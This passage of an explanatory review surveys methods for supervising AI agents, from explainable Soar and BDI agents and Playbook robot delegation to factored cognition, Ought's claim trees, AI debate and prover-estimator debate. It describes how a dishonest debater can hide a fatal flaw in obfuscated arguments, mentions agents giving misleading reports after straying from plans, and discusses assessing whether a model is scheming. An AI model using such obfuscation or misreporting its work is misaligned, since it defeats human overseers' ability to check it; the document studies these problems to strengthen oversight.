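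*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) gives a similar example, in which a simulated team always throws a grenade into a room before entering. If the programmers wrote this as a fixed procedure, the system cannot explain the grenade. Someone can write an explanation by hand, but has to update it whenever the behaviour changes, or it will become false. In a later project, Core and colleagues worked with a virtual doctor that had hundreds of Soar rules, and started by linking only the rules about trust to English explanations. They also found bugs in the doctor's model of physical actions while preparing it for explanation.

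Explanations also exposed faults in Full Spectrum Command. Early versions let officers ask about squads and smaller teams. Van Lent and colleagues report that the developers removed these questions partly to keep officers focused on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that didn't follow Army doctrine. Nobody could see these departures just by watching the soldiers. The decision made some sense for a training game, since a company commander deals mainly with platoons. But removing levels can hide faults even as it makes a display easier to read, and a supervisor who wants to check the program needs the level that the developers removed.

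The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it, 88 percent rated its realism excellent or adequate, and 60 percent thought it had high training value. The evaluation didn't test the explanations.

### Finding the right action taken for the wrong reason

Explanations are most useful when a program behaves correctly by luck. Core and colleagues imagine a simulated rifleman who never checks the rules of engagement before firing. Someone who only watches would have to wait until the rifleman fires at a forbidden target to see the fault, but asking about any single shot might reveal it immediately.

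In 2006, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt tested a version of this idea in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, using VISTA, a toolkit for building displays of what simulated agents are doing. Debrief had been closely tied to TacAir-Soar and slowed it down, so VISTA uses a separate agent, not the one flying, to reconstruct what happened from a log and explain it.

The explaining agent also uses information that the log lacks, including the designers' reasons for how they organised the pilot's goals. A user who selects a goal can read about its purpose, the conditions that led the pilot to adopt it, and why the pilot isn't pursuing the alternatives. VISTA draws on a broader range of information than Debrief, but it lacks Debrief's direct access to the decision. The designers' reasons describe how the pilot should work, and they could be out of date or wrong for the pilot that flew.

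Twelve people took part in the test. Six were software testers, and six were knowledge engineers with experience programming agents of this kind. Half of each group used the full explanation display, and the other half used a reduced display with the sort of information an ordinary simulator provides. Everyone read a description of a correct intercept and then watched recordings of three missions in random order. The pilot did everything correctly in one mission, chose the wrong missile in another, and began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed in the third.

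Both groups did well when a mistake was visible in the aircraft's behaviour. They differed when the pilot took the right action, or nearly the right one, for the wrong reason. Most users of the explanation display detected errors more consistently across the missions. They also described the pilot's unseen decisions better and were more accurate about times and distances. The two professions performed about equally.

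The result is useful because the task is close to what a supervisor does, but Taylor and colleagues summarise it without scores, and only six people used each display. The displays also differed in several ways. The fuller one included the pilot's goals and the explanations, but it also listed the enemy's range and bearing and the mission's milestones, so the better answers about distance could easily have come from the range reading. A cleaner test would give both groups the same flight data and goals, and add the explanations for only one of them.

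### Explanations generated from a goal tree

Other researchers generated explanations from belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which keep an explicit record of their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have committed to. Programmers can write such an agent's possible behaviour as a tree in which some goals need all their subgoals and others need just one of several alternatives. Conditions in the tree determine when each alternative is available, so the tree contains some of the reasons that Full Spectrum Command lacked.

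Researchers then had to decide how much of the tree to include in an answer. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers and colleagues, 2010) compared four ways of generating explanations by asking 20 trainees which they found most useful. *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) had 30 people rate explanations of 11 actions by an agent that makes pancakes, with ten people for each of three methods. The methods explained an action by giving the goal directly above it, the belief that made it possible, or what the agent would do next.

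Explaining an action by the goal above it did slightly better on average, but with groups of ten this is weak evidence. It is more useful to know that the best method depended on the action. For three of the 11 actions, people preferred to hear what came next. Participants also composed their own explanations from the tree, and the goal above the action never seemed to be enough by itself. For instance, if the agent had picked one of several alternatives, they also needed the conditions behind the choice. A supervisor who sees only which goal a task serves would miss these conditions.

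Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with a single reason are too short. People in their survey were particularly likely to favor explanations that included the agent's preferences.

Longer explanations have their own problem. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card, or free and better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there. It can also buy good coffee from a shop. The agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full answer has six parts:

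- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann wasn't in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Most people who ask would be asking something narrower, such as why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card. The agent can answer this with two of the six parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. To shorten the answer, the program finds the lowest goal in the tree that both actions share, which here is getting a staff card. It drops all the goals they share, because these can't explain the choice between them. It also drops reasons for choices made higher up, such as kitchen coffee over shop coffee, and conditions that mattered only for earlier actions.

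Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees and found that it shortened explanations considerably. A study with people found some evidence that they preferred the narrower answers and that these answers increased their trust, their sense of understanding and their confidence that the system was correct. It found no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations people given the full explanation scored lower on these measures than people given no explanation.

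These BDI studies mostly measured people's opinions of explanations, whereas the small VISTA experiment tested whether people could find errors. The results don't contradict each other, because an explanation can raise someone's confidence without helping them notice a mistake. The BDI studies suggest that showing every reason from a goal tree is a poor default. A supervisor may learn more by selecting an action and naming the one they expected instead.

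### What current language agents have kept from Soar

Language agents often write subgoals, but they don't have Soar's cycle. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures, including Soar, with eight general frameworks for running language agents and 42 more specialised systems or studies. They compared mechanisms by what they do, not by whether they share a name. For example, many frameworks save an agent's state in checkpoints, but a checkpoint doesn't open a subgoal when the agent gets stuck.

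Fan and Lan found parts of Soar's method in separate systems. PALADIN identifies the kind of error a tool produced and looks up a suitable recovery. AgentDebugX works out the cause of a failure, attempts a repair and runs the task again. Shepherd can rewind an agent's run, copy it from an earlier point and replay it with changes, leaving the original intact. AgentHER and Reflexion use failed attempts to change later behaviour, somewhat like chunking in Soar.

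None of the reviewed systems combined these parts as Soar does. In Soar, an impasse has a type, such as a tie between operators or the lack of any operator that changes anything, and the type determines what the subgoal has to resolve. Soar works on the subgoal in a separate state and returns only the result to the parent. The chunk then records the conditions under which the solution worked. A language agent that only writes itself a lesson such as "check the file path first" may apply it where those conditions don't hold.

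This combination could help a supervisor, because every subgoal would come with a record of why the agent needed it, and a person or program could check a proposed recovery before it affected the main task. However, the separate state protects only the agent's internal record. TacAir-Soar sent its turning command from the lowest subgoal in the hierarchy, and the aircraft turned immediately. Similarly, an agent that emails a customer from inside a subgoal has already acted by the time anyone reviews the result. Debrief avoided this problem by disconnecting its simulations from the aircraft, and a supervisor who wants to inspect recoveries before they take effect would need a similar barrier.

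The gap may be smaller than Fan and Lan's review suggests. They included only work they had found by 26 July 2026 and don't claim to have found everything. One person coded how fully each system implements a mechanism, and nobody had yet checked the codes independently. Of the six combinations of mechanisms that first seemed to be missing from current agents, one turned out to exist already in a system called GraSP. Fan and Lan propose an experiment to test whether agents would perform better with Soar's combination, but they don't claim that agents would. The idea would fail if agents misdiagnosed their impasses, corrupted the parent's state or kept repeating the same failures.

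## Directing robot teams through a shared task hierarchy

An instructor could question TacAir-Soar's decisions after a flight, but someone in charge of a team at work also has to give orders, often while busy with something else. Playbook is an interface for commanding groups of robots or unmanned aircraft. Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and their colleagues modelled it on the playbooks of sports teams. A captain calls a play by name, and the players, who all know it, work out the details on the field.

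In Playbook, the operator and the machines share one hierarchy of tasks. The operator can give an order at any level, from a whole mission down to a single point on a flight path, and planning software fills in the levels below. Miller, Funk and colleagues wrote in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002) that it reportedly took four or five people to control one unmanned aircraft over Afghanistan. DARPA, the US military research agency which ran the programme they worked on, wanted one person to control five or more.

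### One play from call to execution

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes an operator planning an attack on an enemy airfield with several unmanned aircraft. The prototype offers three plays, and the operator picks "Airfield Denial". In the shared hierarchy, this play always includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and may also include an attack on the air defences. The operator doesn't have to specify any of this.

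The operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, most easily by clicking on a map. They can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the software, or go further down the hierarchy. If they open the flying-in task, for example, they can choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out, and set the points along the route.

The planner uses hierarchical task networks (HTNs) and tracks limits such as deadlines and available aircraft. As the operator makes choices, the planner can grey out options that are no longer possible. When the operator hands over the plan, the planner fills the gaps without changing the operator's choices, or reports why it can't, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel available. The operator can review the result and undo choices. Another program adjusts the accepted plan from moment to moment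 during the mission, and ordinary control software steers the aircraft. An operator could get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

Miller and colleagues end the operator's view of the hierarchy at the lowest task a person would want to command, such as moving to a position, while the software breaks tasks down further, to the control of flaps and fuel injectors. Approving a flap setting of 3.17 degrees in advance would be pointless, because nobody can know that the aircraft needs it until a fraction of a second beforehand. Hiding the lower levels concealed faults in Full Spectrum Command, but it is safer when the software that handles them is known to be reliable.

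### Five ways to delegate

Miller distinguishes five ways to give instructions, which a supervisor can combine. The examples here are about an assistant booking a trip.

| The supervisor gives | Example | The subordinate must | The supervisor can leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Get me to Los Angeles by Monday" | Achieve it by any available means | How to travel |
| A full or partial plan | "Book a flight, then a rental car" | Follow it, whatever the outcome | The purpose of the trip, and any details the plan omits |
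| Things to avoid | "No overnight flights" | Avoid them | Which of the remaining options to take |
| Things to include | "Stop in Denver on the way" | Include them | How to fit them in |
| Priorities | "Arriving early matters more than the price" | Get the best result by that standard | What to do in situations nobody foresaw |

With the first four, a subordinate who can't comply has to report it.

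The difference between a goal and a plan matters for oversight because a subordinate given only a plan has done its duty once it has followed the steps, even if they get a traveller to a meeting too late. The Playbook prototypes let operators specify plans and things to include. Their hierarchy listed tasks and only implied the goals, so an operator could order an airfield-denial mission but could not order that the airfield be out of use by the end. Someone still had to check whether the mission had served its purpose.

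Miller's team built the fifth method into a separate system that allocates communications capacity on a battlefield. A commander writes rules and gives each one a value. The software scores a possible allocation by adding up the values of the rules it satisfies. If getting medical requests through is worth 10 points, getting weather maps through is worth 3, and there is room for only one of them, sending the medical requests scores higher. The commander can write the rules long before anyone knows which messages will arrive.

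A supervisor also has to decide what a subordinate may do without asking. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, lists levels of authority ranging from acting without reporting back to only commenting on the supervisor's plan. Different branches of one task can have different levels. On a flight to photograph a target, the operator might insist on approving the choice of aircraft but leave the route to the software. Playbook had mostly used one level, at which the software made a plan and submitted it for approval. With a goal tree for language agents, a supervisor could let an agent search freely on one branch and, on another, require it to ask before spending money.

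### Capture the flag with four and eight robots

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in three experiments. Participants played RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, with up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could either steer robots by setting waypoints on a map or call plays.

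In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened their missions. In the second experiment, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they rated their workload slightly higher. Manual control is useful when a play turns out to be a poor fit for the situation.

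The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Furukawa, who took part in the research, writes in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* that some interfaces restricted the level of the commands and some restricted how many robots a command could apply to. A play was a programmed behaviour such as patrolling the border, and a superplay combined several plays into a strategy for a group, such as defence.

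| A command applies to | Waypoints only | Plays only | Superplays only | Any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | Tested | Tested | | |
| All robots | Tested | | Tested | |
| Any number the operator selects | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

Participants did better with the four flexible interfaces (bottom row) when they had four robots, but this advantage disappeared when they had eight. They also reported a higher workload with eight robots, and with interfaces that offered only waypoints. In one passage, Furukawa describes the advantage as "somewhat reduced" rather than gone, so it seems to have shrunk, but it is less clear by how much.

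Furukawa suggests that choosing among so many options took up the effort that flexibility was supposed to save. An operator who can select any group of robots has 15 possible groups with four robots and 255 with eight. Operators don't consider every group, but they still have to decide which robots do what while the game continues.

To test this explanation, Furukawa simulated operators using the eight interfaces, with 1,000 runs for each interface and team size. The simulated workload was high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots. However, Furukawa built the simulation on the assumptions that decisions take longer when there are more options and that, for nearly every type of command, operators have to step in twice as often with eight robots. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation is consistent with the results, but it isn't independent evidence for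 the explanation.

The experiment doubled the number of opponents along with the number of robots. A participant with eight robots had more to supervise and faced a harder game, so the result can't show how much of the difficulty came from supervision alone.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A simple calculation shows why there is no fixed limit. Suppose each robot can work alone for *N* seconds before it needs attention, and the operator then spends *I* seconds on it. During those *N* seconds the operator can attend to *N*/*I* other robots, so the most they can keep working is

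*N*/*I* + 1.

If a robot works alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the limit is five robots. If a more flexible interface doubles the time each decision takes, the limit falls to three. Good plays can raise it again by letting robots work alone for longer. The formula overestimates the limit because it assumes robots never need attention at the same moment.

*Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) lists a more balanced mental workload among the possible benefits of flexible delegation. The RoboFlag results suggest that this benefit depends on how often the operator has to use the flexibility. An operator directing a large team may need more standing orders and fewer choices.

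Software can also make some of the decisions. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that combines plays with programs that assign vehicles, plan routes and recommend courses of action. The paper reports that operators managed a dozen simulated vehicles effectively while defending a base. Eight robots is therefore not a general limit on human supervision, even though it was too many for flexible control to help in one game.

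*N* and *I* may be very different for language agents. A coding agent can often wait for an answer without losing anything, whereas a robot that waits in capture the flag may lose the game. But an operator can see at a glance that a robot has gone the wrong way, while finding a mistake in an agent's code or research may take an hour. A supervisor who hurries may keep ten agents busy by approving work without properly checking it.

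### Later tests with gamers and pilots

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested plays with 12 young men who were regular video gamers and had no experience as pilots. Working in pairs, they shared three or five simulated drones and had to track military vehicles, mark civilian ones, fire on armed targets and answer chat messages. Each pair tried manual control, a set of camera-management tools, and three plays written for these tasks.

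Participants scored 66 percent of the possible points with plays, 62 percent with manual control and 48 percent with the camera tools. The difference between plays and manual control was not statistically significant, but plays did help with particular tasks. In the urban area, participants took about 33 seconds to deal with an armed target when they used plays, compared with 65 seconds under manual control. The overall score did not account for speed. However, participants answered only 55 percent of chat messages when they used plays, compared with 64 percent under manual control, perhaps because they concentrated too narrowly on the main tasks.

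*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) tested a related system with eight German Air Force pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated fighter while commanding several unmanned aircraft. The pilot could assign a task to the whole team or to one aircraft, or could specify the task's place in that aircraft's schedule or its exact time. A planner adjusted the schedule around each new task in two missions, and the pilots had to do this themselves in two others.

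The planner saved an average of 0.9 seconds per task. This probably understates the benefit, because the researchers excluded all times above 20 seconds and most of those came from manual planning. The pilots chose different levels of delegation. Some nearly always picked the place in the schedule, while others preferred to name an aircraft and let the planner do the rest. When several aircraft had to work together, the pilots gave a single order to the team in 81 percent of cases. Doing so was 9.5 seconds faster on average than assigning the parts separately. Pilots reassigned only nine of the 105 individual tasks the planner created from these orders, and the planner had given all nine to the pilot's own aircraft.

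Pilots took about 20 seconds to find and correct a planning error with the planner and about 180 seconds without it, because the planner pointed out conflicts. Heilemann and colleagues had expected the opposite. There were only five errors, too few for a firm conclusion, and the pilots had made them all. The pilots trusted the unmanned aircraft and spent little time monitoring them. Heilemann and colleagues recommend that future studies build failures into the planner and the aircraft's agents. Until someone does, it remains unclear whether pilots who delegate this way would notice a failure in time.

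### What doesn't carry over to language agents

Playbook uses tasks that people have defined in advance. An operator who approves "Airfield Denial" knows which subtasks the planner can include, and the control software can carry out the lowest-level ones reliably. An orchestrator, by contrast, often breaks each job down in a new way. A subtask such as "review the main competitors" has no agreed set of steps, so a supervisor who approves it knows much less about what will happen.

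The planner's checks are also hard to reproduce for language agents. Playbook can reject a target that is out of range because its designers programmed it to account for fuel, but many tasks for language agents have no requirements that exact. Miller's requirement that a subordinate report when it can't comply helps only if the agent recognises that it can't.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that delegation also relies on unstated rules and priorities. A football captain needn't tell players not to shoot their opponents. Machines had little of this common sense, so engineers gave them fixed safeguards, such as flying back to a set point after losing the control signal. Language models know far more about ordinary conventions, which makes short instructions more practical. But a supervisor can't look up which conventions a model will follow in a given case, as they could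 with a programmed safeguard.

Miller also assumed that machines, "to date at least", never deliberately mislead a supervisor about whether they are following instructions. A supervisor of language agents can't rely on that assumption. Agents' reports can be misleading even without intent to deceive, as were those from the coding agents that strayed from their plans.

People could write and test plays for language agents that do routine work, such as processing refunds. But Fern and colleagues warn that plays help when similar tasks come up regularly, and that a small set is unlikely to suit work that changes often. For an unfamiliar job, the supervisor would have to examine an untested task breakdown.

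## Judging an argument one step at a time

An untested task breakdown is especially hard to examine when one person can't judge the whole job. Factored cognition, which divides hard thinking into many small tasks, is meant for such cases. In *Factored Cognition*, the research organisation Ought proposed that people supervise a system's reasoning steps instead of rating only its final results. For example, rating a recommended medical treatment requires knowing which treatment is best, while checking one step of the reasoning might only require deciding whether a particular trial supports a particular statement.

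Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, hoped to train AI systems on this principle. A person with a few minutes to answer a question could pass subquestions to other people, who could do the same. Together they would form a tree in which nobody does much work. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how a model could learn to imitate such a tree. Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then answers harder questions by giving parts of them to the model, and the developers train a new model to imitate the two working together. They repeat this many times. If every question has two subquestions, ten rounds produce a model that imitates a tree with about a thousand people at the bottom.

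*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed another method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems make short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can break a claim into subclaims and follow one branch down to something small enough for the judge to check. An honest debater who knows of a flaw should be able to lead the judge to it, so the judge doesn't have to read the rest of the tree.

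Both methods assume that hard problems divide into small parts, and that a judge who sees one part can tell whether it is sound.

### Dividing the work

Ought used volunteers to test dividing work. In its relay experiments, each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and left notes for the next. They made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. This result is weak evidence against dividing work, because each problem received only about 70 minutes of work on average and some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone. In other experiments, participants split reading-comprehension questions into subquestions. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split.

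John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought ordinary office work had already shown that the relay approach would fail. In a deliberately one-sided essay from 2022, he argued that people are bad at dividing problems that nobody has divided before. One example was a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. An engineer who agreed with Wentworth had worked on teams where the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, which someone who saw only the laser would not have thought of.

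Wentworth also expected large trees to spread persuasive mistakes. Someone near the bottom might wrongly but convincingly claim that the person at the top urgently needs to hear their message. People pass on what convinces them, so such messages would tend to travel upwards even if everyone meant well.

Other researchers replied that copies of an AI model would avoid many of the problems of an office. Copies can share one goal, so they have less reason for office politics. Developers can also work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. One of these researchers had predicted before the relays began that ten minutes would be too short to explain a hard problem, and would have been more optimistic about half-hour turns. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but wanted people to test it.

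Factories show that some problems divide very well. Wentworth answered that a general strategy for AI alignment needs nearly every problem to divide well, and that a single essential subproblem that doesn't could ruin the result.

This criticism applies mostly to work done in pieces. A supervisor could instead let one capable agent do the whole job and then ask for a tree that makes the result easier to check. The agent would have the overview that the relay participants lacked, and the judges would only have to check its steps.

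### Ought's claim trees

William Saunders and colleagues at Ought tested this kind of checking in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built a tree of evidence for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations from the review to rebut each step.

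The trees came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw supporting quotations and a rebuttal. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and different judges checked different steps. One judge might see a single subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim with all its subclaims and estimate how likely the claim was to be true if every subclaim were. This second judge checked how the claim was split into subclaims, which nobody did in the workshop example.

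Ought combined the estimates with a weakest-step rule, under which a claim passes only if every step in its tree passes. This makes sense when the claim needs every step, but it is too strict when the steps are separate pieces of evidence. A claim with three good reasons and one bad one fails, even if the three would have been enough to support it.

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements across the three depths. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell which were true. Depth-2 trees had about four steps each, and at the settings that Ought highlighted, the judges did much better with them:

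| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

Ten of the 11 claims that passed were true, a precision of 0.91. But only 10 of the 24 true claims passed, a recall of 0.42. Ought cared most about precision. A supervisor would too if approving a false claim were more dangerous than rejecting a true one.

At least four people judged each step and they often disagreed, so Ought had to choose which estimate to use and how high it had to be for the step to pass. It chose both settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 0.80. At depth 2, the best settings were to take almost the lowest estimate for each step and pass the step if that estimate was above 23 percent.

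A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgements on average, and one very low estimate was usually enough to reject the claim. If mistakes were independent, 14 of the 24 true claims would be rejected even if each judge wrongly gave such a low estimate only 2.7 percent of the time. The rule probably worked because most judges were too trusting. Their average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, even for false claims, so an occasional sceptical judge was valuable.

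Other settings gave much worse results:

| Estimate used for each step | It had to be above | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Passing every claim would have given a precision of 0.49, so 0.60 is only a small improvement. The 0.91 might well be lower on a new set of reviews, because Ought chose the settings to suit these 49 trees.

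It is also unclear whether the extra level of the tree helped. At depth 1, the best settings gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, and Ought did not conclude that depth 2 was better. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text. The experiment suggests that people can sometimes reject a false claim by checking isolated steps, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably or that deeper trees help.

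### Evidence that was missing from the step

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Ought examined the false claims that passed under the 25th-percentile setting and discussed nine, although a precision of 0.60 implies there were eight.

One was a claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the movie as being about "slumming brats". A reader who saw only these phrases could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom is described elsewhere in the review as a college graduate. But the remarks that showed this were scattered through the review, so the rebutting expert could not fit them into a short quotation. In cases like this, a claim seemed more than 60 percent likely based on the quotations but less than 10 percent likely based on the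 whole review.

Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. A judge could easily infer that the politics were the reason for the excitement, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutting expert could only use quotations, and no quotation from the review would have shown that a reason was missing.

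Missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine mistakes. This missing evidence resembles the projector rental in the workshop example, which no agent's spending cap covered. Ought proposed simplifying each step and letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, but had not tested either change.

Splitting a review into quotations also weakened the case for some true claims. One reviewer expressed approval of a film through a long description of a decent woman who suffers one small insult after another. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but a judge can't learn much about the film's quality from any single sentence. Six of the 12 true claims that failed did so partly because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous in this way.

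### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A person could have read every step of Ought's trees, but debate was meant for arguments far too long for that. Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with such arguments in *Debate update* (2020). They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics, and they changed the rules to stop several tricks. For instance, a debater could mislead the judge by combining correct statements, so they let the opponent challenge whether the statements supported the answer. But they found no way to stop what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither debater knew how to find.

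For example, a dishonest debater might argue that a huge number *N* is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that *N* isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take far too long. The smaller factor is at most √*N*, so the dishonest debater can divide the numbers from 2 to √*N* into two halves and claim that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which one.

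The same trick works in logic. Suppose *F* is false, and the debater picks an unrelated statement *A* that has an even chance of being true. The debater then argues for *F* in two steps, "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The error is in the second step if *A* is true, and only in the first if *A* is false, because in logic an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false. The debater can split each step again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. Someone who checks ten of them at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

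Searching the tree from the top, one level at a time, is no faster here than checking the leaves one by one, because nobody can tell which half contains the error.

An argument can also fail without any deception. If each of 100 necessary steps has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right. A rule that judges the argument by its weakest step would pass it, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one step is wrong, so the conclusion probably doesn't follow. Reducing the error rate to 0.01 percent per step, perhaps by having several agents vote on each step, would reduce that chance to about 1 percent. Voting doesn't help if no voter can recognise the error.

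A judge who rejected every long argument that depends on all its steps would reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano point out that honest and dishonest arguments of this form look almost the same to a judge. In both cases, one debater considers a flaw unlikely, the other insists that there must be one, and nearly every step the judge inspects is fine.

An honest debater can't always offer a shorter argument. An expert may know the answer from long experience but need hundreds of steps to justify it to someone who lacks that experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about computation. The version of an argument that a person could judge may be too long for an AI system to write out, even if the system's own version is short. A tree written for a judge may therefore differ greatly from the reasoning that produced the answer. Such a tree describes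 the work without controlling it, like a plan that an agent writes but doesn't follow.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. It has two players, a prover and an estimator, and works roughly like this:

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
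2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They divide that subclaim in turn and continue until a person can judge the last one.

At each level, the prover wins or loses points depending on whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with the previous ones. At the bottom, the person's judgement replaces the estimate.

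Suppose a dishonest prover presents ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90 percent is too low, the subclaim is true nine times in ten and the prover gains 0.1 points. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

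This leaves out the scaling of points between levels. The prover gains nothing from hiding the flaw, and the estimator does not have to find it. In a code review, the estimator could similarly give low probabilities to claims that untested functions work. An honest programmer would then have to supply tests.

An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim in its tree correctly and the tree is stable. Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the claim above them. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the probability that the answer above them changes must be at most *ρε*, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

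A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has a *ρ* of 10. If each subclaim has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim fails could be as high as 50 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of argument with one that relies on a majority of scientific studies. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong before the majority was lost. Here *ρ* is 4, and a 5 percent error rate gives at most a 20 percent chance of losing the majority.

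The difference grows with the depth of the tree. With three levels and ten subclaims at each split, a critic who picks branches at random would need about 10³ = 1,000 debates to find one hidden flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with *ρ*³, which is 64 when *ρ* is 4. If every subclaim is necessary, *ρ* is 10 and the advantage disappears.

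The protection against a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average score low, as long as each split has few subclaims. Their bound includes a factor of 8 for every subclaim in a split, or 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. This limits the method, which has the greatest advantage when a claim rests on many separate pieces of evidence.

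The method therefore handles obfuscated arguments by rejecting them, along with honest arguments that are equally fragile. Long mathematical proofs are often this fragile, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give those to a program that checks proofs. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Their main theorem at first defined stability incorrectly, an error they have since corrected. The result is mathematical, and they leave it to later experiments to test whether language models learn to debate honestly under these rules.

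### Parts that still need judgement

The proofs assume that a person can judge the last subclaim correctly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this holds for much of AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable agent is safe. People or agents then combine the results into an estimate of how likely that agent is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

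One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment is. For example, researchers may have found a reliable way to detect deception in a small model they had trained to deceive, and a judge has to decide how much this reveals about a larger model that might have learned to deceive on its own. The question is small and clearly stated, but experts could disagree about the answer and nobody can look it up. If the judge gets it wrong, the whole assessment may be wrong too.

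Bowkis and colleagues also argue that current methods can't properly combine results whose errors are related. Suppose ten papers each indicate that an agent is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be one in ten billion. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and all mislead if it is wrong. If the theory has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5 percent. This is a cross-subtask failure, because a reviewer could check each paper and agree with its stated uncertainty, and the combined estimate could still be far too confident.

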